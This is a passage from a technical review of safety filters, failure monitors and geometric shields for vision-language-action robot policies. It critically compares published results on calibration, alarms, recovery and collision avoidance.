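| Small real car (30, 60, 90) | 89.0 / 88.2 | 83.7 / 83.7 | 77.2 / 77.2 |

The scores only partly support the hypothesis that single networks do well at short horizons and forecasting does better at long ones, although Mao and colleagues conclude that their results support it. Forecasting scored higher at every horizon for the racing car and at the middle horizon for the cart, but at none for the real car. Four of the nine comparisons are exact ties, which is unusual for separately trained networks, so some of these figures may be copying errors.

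Even for the racing car, only one forecasting design beat the single networks at 120 and 180 steps. It describes each image with codes from a learned list. The other three designs use ordinary latents and scored lower than all the single networks at both horizons.

Forecasting has a clearer advantage in reducing missed hazards, the errors that matter most for a shield. At 180 steps, the single networks misclassified 43% to 54% of the racing car's unsafe situations as safe, compared with 34% to 36% for the forecasting predictors. The three weaker forecasting designs must therefore have raised more false alarms. On the real car at 90 steps, the two kinds of predictor missed similar shares of unsafe situations.

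Forecast images can also be distorted, which causes errors that single networks avoid. One classifier was almost perfect on real images of the racing car but labeled 53% of the unsafe situations safe when given badly distorted forecasts. Mao and colleagues reduced this to 7% by adjusting the classifier to each new image. They make several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and change the classifier slightly so that its outputs for the copies agree.

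### What a calibrated probability means

Verdicts become less reliable the further ahead a predictor looks, so Mao and colleagues recommend predicting a probability instead. The probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. Suppose a predictor gives 100 situations a 90% chance of staying safe, and 70 of them do. It gives another 100 situations a 40% chance, and 50 stay safe. The first group is off by 20 percentage points and the second by 10. The expected calibration error is the average over all predictions:

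0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15

Calibration corrects this by replacing each score with the frequency observed in separate recordings, so 90% becomes 70% and 40% becomes 50%. Isotonic regression, which worked best for the racing car, does this without ever giving a higher score a lower probability. At the longest horizons, calibration reduced the simplest single network's error from 0.139 to 0.009 for the racing car, from 0.739 to 0.006 for the cart, and from 0.280 to 0.075 for the real car.

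A calibrated predictor can still fail to distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones. If 80% of situations turn out safe, a predictor that always gives 80% has a calibration error of zero. The Brier score penalizes such a predictor because it measures the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The constant predictor scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and a perfect one scores 0. After calibration, a forecasting predictor had the best score at the longest horizon for the racing car (0.05, compared with 0.09), but a single network had the best score for the cart (0.04, compared with 0.08). The two were almost equal for the real car.

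Mao and colleagues also give each probability a margin of error. They group predictions with similar scores, draw many samples from each group, and record how far the average prediction is from the share of situations that stayed safe. They then use conformal calibration to set a margin that covers 95% of these errors. The margin averaged 9 percentage points for the racing car, which would turn a prediction of 85% into a range from 76% to 94%. This range applies to the average of many similar situations, not to a single run.

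The method needs many labelled failures, and the dangers must be visible to the camera. Labelling more than 10,000 images for the real car took 5 to 10 hours. The estimated probability is also specific to one policy, so it may be high even when braking could still prevent the failure.

### Scoring an action without a forecast

A critic can take the proposed action into account without predicting its result. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara and colleagues tested whether this makes a world model unnecessary. In one version of their filter, the critic rated the next latent, as predicted by a world model. In the other, the critic rated the current latent and the proposed action.

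In one of three simulated tasks, a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. The table shows the average number of violations per run for three image encoders. Without a filter, the average was 4.98.

| Encoder | Frozen, with forecast | Frozen, critic only | Fine-tuned, critic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one summary per image | 3.64 | 1.28 | 0.42 |
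| DINOv2, all image patches | 1.86 | 3.52 | 4.62 |
| R3M, trained on first-person videos | 8.14 | 1.88 | 0.44 |

The forecast helped with the detailed patch latents, which the world model predicted well, but hurt with R3M, whose predicted images were visibly worse. Across six encoders and three tasks, the frozen filter had fewer violations with the forecast in 10 of 18 cases and fewer without it in the other 8, so neither method was better overall.

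The critic's advantage is that engineers can fine-tune its encoder without retraining a world model, which took one to two days for each encoder and task. The fine-tuned critic had fewer violations than the frozen filter with a forecast in 13 of 18 cases, but fine-tuning often made the filter too cautious. In a driving task that the unfiltered policy always completed, the policy finished only 6% to 32% of runs with the fine-tuned filters.

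If the latent includes a memory that the world model updates at every step, as in Dreamer, the critic needs the world model even if it never uses a forecast, because it relies on that memory to judge speed. Designers can avoid this dependence by giving the critic several recent images or a separate speed reading. Tabbara and colleagues trained their critics in simulators, but a robot that must not spill anything while it learns may still need a world model for training, as the arm with the bag of sweets did.

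### Reading a policy's activations

A VLA policy already processes the images and the instruction, so a monitor can use its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFE* that when a policy was failing, its activations fell into the same region even in different tasks. They trained a network of one or two layers to turn the activations into a failure score. The training data needed only one label per run, success or failure.

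The alarm threshold changes during a run. Conformal calibration sets it from successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs ever crosses it. This limits false alarms only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, and it does not limit missed failures.

Gu and colleagues tested three VLA policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, on tasks absent from the monitor's training data. The monitor's average AUROC in simulation was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative, which measures the distance to stored activations. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per decision. Comparing ten sampled actions gave slightly better results for some policies but made them 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

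The labels record whether the robot completed its task, not whether it caused harm. Fan and colleagues found runs that were successful but unsafe, and a monitor trained on these labels would treat such runs as good examples.

#### High accuracy and frequent false alarms

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studies warnings that come shortly before a failure. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut OpenVLA's success rate on five LIBERO-10 tasks from 57% to 17%. A simple linear monitor then learned to recognise the model's activations in the last steps before a failure.

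Within failed runs, the monitor separated these steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. That figure is probably too high because training and test runs began from the same states. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. With normal images, the monitor raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still give so many warnings because dangerous steps are rare. In a failed run of 500 steps, for example, the last 16 might count as dangerous. A monitor that flags 5% of the other 484 steps produces about 24 false flags, more than the 16 steps it is supposed to find. Mahato and Ren set their threshold so that 5% of the steps in normal runs exceeded it, and a warning began after two such steps in a row. Gu and colleagues set theirs to control the share of whole runs with a false alarm, which is more useful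 to an operator.

More recent monitors score better in familiar conditions. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, a 2026 paper on recovery for VLA policies, reports an AUROC of 0.977 on 2,772 separate runs of π0.5, of which 135 failed. At the normal threshold, the monitor flagged 80% of the failures and 2% of the successes. A lower threshold raised these figures to 96% and 6.1%. That is about 130 failures and 160 successes, so more than half of the alarms would be false.

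Failures are harder to predict in unfamiliar conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested Gu and colleagues' method on a real arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. With π0, the method's F1 score was 0.41, averaged over nine thresholds. A monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because most runs failed. Training and calibrating on runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions raised the method's score to 0.54, still below 0.73. With π0-FAST, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

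Other monitors need no examples of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes one that looks for unusual activations and inconsistent actions. This monitor can miss confident failures, such as when a policy ignores the instruction and smoothly does something else.

### When the world model is surprised

A world model can also be used to raise an alarm without judging whether a predicted future is safe. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a world model only on normal runs of a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. The model's predictions should be less accurate when something unusual happens, so a large difference between the predicted and actual latent can serve as an alarm. Cao and Bansal's pessimistic filter uses the same difference to set its level of caution.

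Ward and colleagues compared this prediction error with the model's own uncertainty, meaning how widely it spreads its prediction. Unlike an ensemble's disagreement, this takes only one model. The test set had seven normal runs and nine in which the robot failed, usually by dropping the cable:

| Alarm signal | Failures detected | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 88% | 12% |
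| Model's uncertainty | 95% | 12% |

With only 16 runs, the difference could be due to chance. Ward and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is more reliable because a single prediction can be right by luck even in an unfamiliar situation. Uncertainty can also be computed before the next image arrives. In one run it rose sharply while the gripper still held the cable it was about to drop.

The method could not have guaranteed a much lower false alarm rate, because its threshold came from seven normal runs. By the rule k/(N + 1), the lowest rate that seven runs can guarantee is 1/8, or 12.5%. Harmless changes, such as a different background colour, may also trigger the alarm.

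Ho, Ginting and colleagues combined such an alarm with a classifier for known failures in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026). On a robot that reads gauges at industrial sites, the combined system distinguished successes, known failures and unfamiliar situations with more than 90% accuracy, and did so earlier than a human observer. *Foresight* (2026) describes a monitor that judges a world model's predicted latents and doesn't need access to the policy's activations. The computation this monitor requires makes it less suitable for fast movements.

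### What to do after an alarm

An alarm indicates that the policy is likely to fail, but not which action would prevent the failure. Stopping is often reasonable, but an arm that stops with a pan of wax over a hotplate lets the wax overheat. Bolla's tests showed that a score for the current situation cannot rank alternative actions either.

Many studies predict failures but don't test how to respond to them. Gu and colleagues suggest stopping the task or letting a person take over, but they tested neither option. *VLA-FAIL* leaves human takeover to future work.

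Mahato and Ren tried three automatic responses: sending a command that does nothing, repeating the last action, and ending the run. They don't regard any of these as a way to recover. When the camera was partly covered, ending the run whenever the best monitor raised an alarm cut short 91 of 100 runs. The policy had completed 17 of 100 such runs when it wasn't interrupted, so at least 8 of the runs that ended early would probably have succeeded.

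The monitor in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) raises an alarm and predicts the type of failure, which can help to select a response. In one demonstration, a real gripper was about to miss a mushroom and hit the table. The system paused the policy, another model corrected the movement, and the policy continued. The demonstration shows that such a correction is possible, but not how often it works.

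Accurate alarms can reduce the number of successful runs. *RESCUE* (2026) tests monitors by comparing what happens with and without an intervention from the same state. Suppose 20 of 100 runs would fail without intervention, and a monitor raises the alarm in 16 of those 20 and in 8 of the 80 that would succeed. If intervening makes 4 of the 16 succeed but 5 of the 8 fail, the number of successes falls from 80 to 79. *RESCUE* reports that some monitors with good detection scores reduce success in this way.

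*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that responding to an alarm can help. Its alarm compares successive, overlapping action chunks and goes off when the planned actions change suddenly. Beforehand, a vision-language model picks out safe intermediate points in the demonstrations, such as the moment just after a grasp. After an alarm, the arm returns to the latest such point it has passed, and the policy starts again from there.

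They tested this on six tasks with a real two-armed robot, with 20 runs per task. In half of the tests, a person disturbed each run until part of the task failed:

| Alarm and response | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| New alarm, return to a safe point | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Older alarm, return to a safe point | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| New alarm, move back until the alarm stops | 66.7% | 20.8% |

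Replacing the alarm lowered performance by about 9 percentage points in the disturbed runs, while replacing the response removed almost all of the benefit. When the arm moved back only until the alarm stopped, it was still on the path that had led to the failure.

The method returns the arm to an earlier position, assuming nothing blocks the way, but it doesn't return the objects to theirs. A robot can pick up a dropped cup and try again, but it can't undo a spill or a broken glass. Zheng and colleagues measured completed tasks, so their results don't show whether the alarm comes early enough to prevent irreversible harm.

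## Checking actions against object positions and geometry

A shield can also reduce each image to a few measurements, such as the objects' positions and their distances from the robot, so that it doesn't have to predict images. A classical shield can then use these measurements, because the robot's next position can be calculated from its known motion. The shield detects the objects, estimates their positions, adds a margin for error, and corrects any motion that would bring the robot too close to them.

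Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, built an early version for four simple simulated tasks, such as following another car. The policy received the whole image, while the shield received only the positions found by an object detector. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, an action is safe if

v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv) < 2B(d − ε)

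Here v is the speed, a the proposed acceleration, B the strongest braking, T the time until the next decision, d the measured distance and ε the margin for position errors. Suppose a vehicle moves at 1 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and has half a second between decisions. If it holds its speed, it travels 0.5 m before the next decision and needs another 0.5 m to stop. With a margin of 0.1 m, the shield allows the vehicle to hold its speed only if the measured distance is more than 1.1 m.

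A theorem prover checked the safety rules. During training, an ordinary learner took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions, depending on the task, while the shielded learner took none and earned about the same reward or more. The proof assumes that the detector locates every relevant object to within a known error. This assumption is plausible for simple shapes on a plain background, but much less so in a kitchen.

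### Correcting an arm's motion

On a cluttered table, a robot arm has to touch some objects and avoid others. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe AEGIS, a shield that works with existing VLA policies without retraining them. It locates the obstacle in three steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and a camera image, and names the object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
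2. A detector finds this object in the image, and depth measurements turn its pixels into points in space.
3. A program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the gripper.

The shield then corrects the policy's motions with a control barrier function h, the distance between the two ellipsoids in metres. The gripper may approach the obstacle at no more than 10h metres per second. In the simulations, a command of 1 moves the gripper at 0.2 m/s, so the limit on the command is 50h. If the obstacle stays still and the gripper doesn't rotate, the allowed command closest to the policy's command u is

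u − max(0, n · u − 50h) · n

where n is the direction from the gripper to the obstacle.

Suppose the obstacle is 1 cm straight ahead, and the policy's command is 0.9 forward and 0.4 to the left. This would move the gripper forward at 18 cm/s, but the limit at this distance is 10 cm/s, or a command of 0.5. The shield reduces the forward part to 0.5 and leaves the sideways part unchanged. After one control step, a twentieth of a second, the gripper is 5 mm closer and the forward limit falls to 0.25. Each step can at most halve the gap, so the gripper keeps moving left without touching the obstacle. At any distance above 1.8 cm, the shield would not have changed the original command.

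Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with added obstacles. Across 1,600 runs, it raised the share of runs without a collision from 17% to 69% for the policy π0.5. Task success rose from 58% to 68%, partly because the unshielded arm often knocked an obstacle in front of the object it needed. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54% to 46%. Avoiding an obstacle can move the arm to heights that are rare in the policy's training data, and the policy may not recover.

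Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the model names the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. Nearly a third of the runs still ended with a collision because these conditions failed or another part of the arm hit something. The shield itself can leave part of the obstacle outside its ellipsoid, because it removes stray measurements by discarding the 20% of points furthest from the obstacle's centre, which may include the obstacle's real edges.

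### Finding obstacles from the policy's attention

Naming obstacles with a vision-language model takes too long to repeat at every step, so these shields usually do it once, at the start. If an obstacle then moves, the shield protects the wrong place. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the slow step by reading the policy's target from its attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the image influences its action.

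They recorded these weights in four runs of π0.5 and found a small set of attention heads, the units that compute the weights, that consistently focused on the object the arm was about to approach. Their shield, KNOWS, uses the best of these heads. It tracks every object and scores each one by the total attention it has received over the last few images, relative to its size. If one object's score is clearly the highest, KNOWS treats that object as the target and the others as obstacles. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle.

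The comparison shield used a single obstacle position, which the simulator supplied at the start of the run. Averaged over the four sets of SafeLIBERO tasks, the share of runs with a collision and the share completed without one were:

| Obstacle | No shield | Position fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | 88% / 12% | 18% / 63% | 24% / 60% |
| Still, in the arm's path | 77% / 20% | 24% / 56% | 31% / 54% |
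| Moving | 76% / 21% | 71% / 26% | 27% / 56% |

With still obstacles, KNOWS did slightly worse than the shield that had the simulator's exact information. When obstacles moved, it prevented most of the collisions that a shield using fixed obstacle positions could not. These obstacles moved more slowly than the arm and stopped after 1.5 seconds. KNOWS updates obstacle positions 20 times a second but makes each correction as if the obstacles were still, so a fast one would be harder to avoid. If no permitted motion exists, the arm stops, which doesn't help if something is moving towards it.

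Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical margin, not a formal proof of safety, because it relaxes the condition that would guarantee a gap between two ellipsoids. They also found that attention weights on the target before the first grasp predicted whether a run would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.89 over 80 runs.

### Protecting the whole arm and what it holds

AEGIS and KNOWS protect only the gripper, so the arm's elbow can still knock over a glass. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) places sample points all over the arm and applies a barrier to each. If every spot on the arm's surface is within 1 cm of a sample point and the shield enlarges every obstacle by 1 cm, no part of the arm can touch an obstacle unless a sample point enters the enlarged region. When the gripper picks something up, the shield adds sample points around the held object. The shield raised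 the share of SafeLIBERO runs without a collision from 23% to 91%, and it also worked on a real arm while people interfered and obstacles moved.

*WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) models each part of the arm and the held object as smooth shapes. Its shield kept the monitored objects safe in 97% of SafeLIBERO runs, but the arm completed the task safely in only 59%, so in about 38% of runs it harmed none of those objects and didn't finish. Zhen and colleagues also point out that their guarantee has a gap at the moment of grasping. When the gripper closes on a cup next to a vase, the cup becomes part of the protected robot and may already be too close to the vase.

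### Mapping every action to a safe one

The barriers above change an action only if it breaks a limit. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, instead pass every action through a module called ATACOM, which converts it into a motion that respects the limits. The module needs the robot's current state, a model of how actions change that state, and safety limits written as smooth functions.

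*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) explains that ATACOM adds an extra variable to each limit, which turns an inequality into an equation. For example, if a gripper has to stay above a table and z is its height in centimetres, the rule z ≥ 0 can become z = μ²/2, where μ is the extra variable. ATACOM then permits only motion along the curve this equation describes. If the policy's command sets how fast μ changes, the height changes at μ times that rate. The same downward command therefore lowers the gripper at 4 cm/s when it is 8 cm above the table, at 2 cm/s when it is 2 cm above, and not at all when it is at the table. For an arm with many joints and limits, ATACOM calculates all the directions of motion that keep the equations true and combines them to produce the permitted motion.

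Tölle and colleagues tested the module on a real arm that plays air hockey. The arm had to keep its end on the table surface, avoid hitting the table and stay within its joint limits. They controlled it with Octo, a general robot policy that they fine-tuned on expert demonstrations. Without the module, Octo severely violated these constraints, and the violations grew as training continued, even though the demonstrations were safe. With the module, it violated none at any stage of training and scored more often.

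The experiment shows that safe demonstrations alone don't make a policy safe. It tests perception less, because the limits concern only the arm and a fixed table, and the policy received the puck's position as numbers. Safety also depends on an accurate model of the arm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) shows that disturbances can still cause violations, though only of bounded size.

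### Keeping the goal in view

Geometry can also describe where a policy is likely to work. *To Do or Not to Do* presents a shield that keeps a robot in positions from which its camera shows the goal and the policy's image encoder recognises the view. For each position near the demonstrated paths, the method multiplies a visibility score by a recognition score, both between 0 and 1. The visibility score falls as the goal moves away from the centre of the image, and the recognition score falls as the rendered view becomes less like the demonstrations. The product is high only when both scores are high, so a position that scores 0.9 for visibility but 0.2 for recognition gets 0.18.

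Positions that fail either test are outside the safe set. Near the boundary, a recovery controller computes the motion closest to the policy's proposal that keeps the robot inside the set. The paper gives the condition for staying in the set correctly, but the inequality it prints for this controller is reversed, so it limits how fast the score may rise instead of how fast it may fall.

On a real robot arm that sorted sweets into a bin, the controller raised one policy's success rate from about 60% to 86% by keeping the policy in familiar situations. With new starting positions, disturbances during the run and unfamiliar objects on the table, the controller raised the rate from 42% to 84%.

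The paper calls this an "execution guarantee", meaning that the policy performs as well as it can from inside the set. The mathematics covers only whether the robot can stay in the set. The policy's success there is an assumption that the experiments support but don't prove. The shield helps the policy do its task but doesn't check for harm, so a robot with a perfect view of a sweet could still knock over a glass beside it. Each new goal also needs its own safe set.

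### When the detector is wrong

A margin lets a barrier tolerate small position errors, but it also rules out some free space. The barrier is therefore less sensitive to these errors than Bolla's ranking of similar proposals, which errors of a few millimetres made worse. Larger errors do more harm, as tests of a robot guide dog show. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (Kim, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) uses a shield that predicts where the robot and its user will be after the next step and checks with LiDAR that the area is clear. In simulation, the shield raised the share of runs without a collision from 32% to 92% with ideal sensors, but only from 52% to 72% with noisy ones. Some of the remaining collisions came from the LiDAR's blind spots.

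*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) allows for larger errors by replacing the single position estimate with a set of possible positions. Conformal calibration controls how often the set contains the true position. As in Carr and colleagues' shield, an action is allowed only if it is safe for every position in the set. Scarbro and colleagues tested this with a small simulated robot that follows a taxiway's centreline, using 15 combinations of position and heading.

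At 95% coverage, the robot seldom got stuck, and it completed its run more often than with a shield that used a single estimate. Higher coverage reduced failures but made the robot get stuck more often. Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the risk of a whole run only when perception is perfect. They leave the proof for imperfect perception to future work, because the shield's interventions can undermine the calibration.

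Missing an object is worse than misjudging its position, because a shield can't put a safety margin around an object it hasn't detected. A missed object breaks the assumptions behind the proofs of Hunt and colleagues and of AEGIS, so neither method protects against hitting it. VLPSA builds its map from depth measurements, so an object that no model recognises can still count as an obstacle. If the depth sensors also miss the object, for instance because another object hides it, VLPSA's guarantee fails too.

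If a detection is missed, the guarantee holds only for limits that don't depend on detection, such as the joint limits and the fixed table in the air hockey test. Conformal calibration can only limit how often the true position falls outside the set. At 95% coverage and 20 decisions a second, this would happen once a second on average, even if the calibration remained valid.

### What distances leave out

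Most tasks require contact, so Zhen and colleagues remove the target, the goal and any supporting surface from the list of obstacles. The shield then no longer prevents the gripper from crushing the cup it is supposed to pick up. A limit on distance also does not control how hard the gripper presses.

Pushed objects cause a similar problem. If the arm pushes a box it is allowed to touch, and the box knocks over a vase, the arm itself may never have come close to the vase. To foresee this, a shield has to predict how the box will move, as Bolla's simulator did.

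Engineers can guard against some spills with a geometric rule, such as a limit on how far a full cup tilts. But the bag of sweets has no such simple rule, so its latent safety filter learned from labelled images.

Geometric corrections take very little computation. AEGIS needs 0.356 milliseconds to correct a motion, whereas Zhong and colleagues cite 16 seconds per action for one system that plans in a learned latent model. The time needed for perception removes much of this advantage. KNOWS needs 49 milliseconds per step, 11 of them for the correction, while the latent filters in Cao and Bansal's tests took 17 to 40 milliseconds. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes running geometric checks in the fast control loop while language models reason about the scene roughly once a second.

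Geometric shields are also easier to check. If AEGIS lets the gripper hit a carton, an engineer can compare the ellipsoid with the real carton, measure the gap and recalculate the correction. This shows whether the detector, the fitted shape or the motion model was at fault. A wrong safety value in a latent filter is much harder to trace, because no single number in the latent has to correspond to anything measurable.
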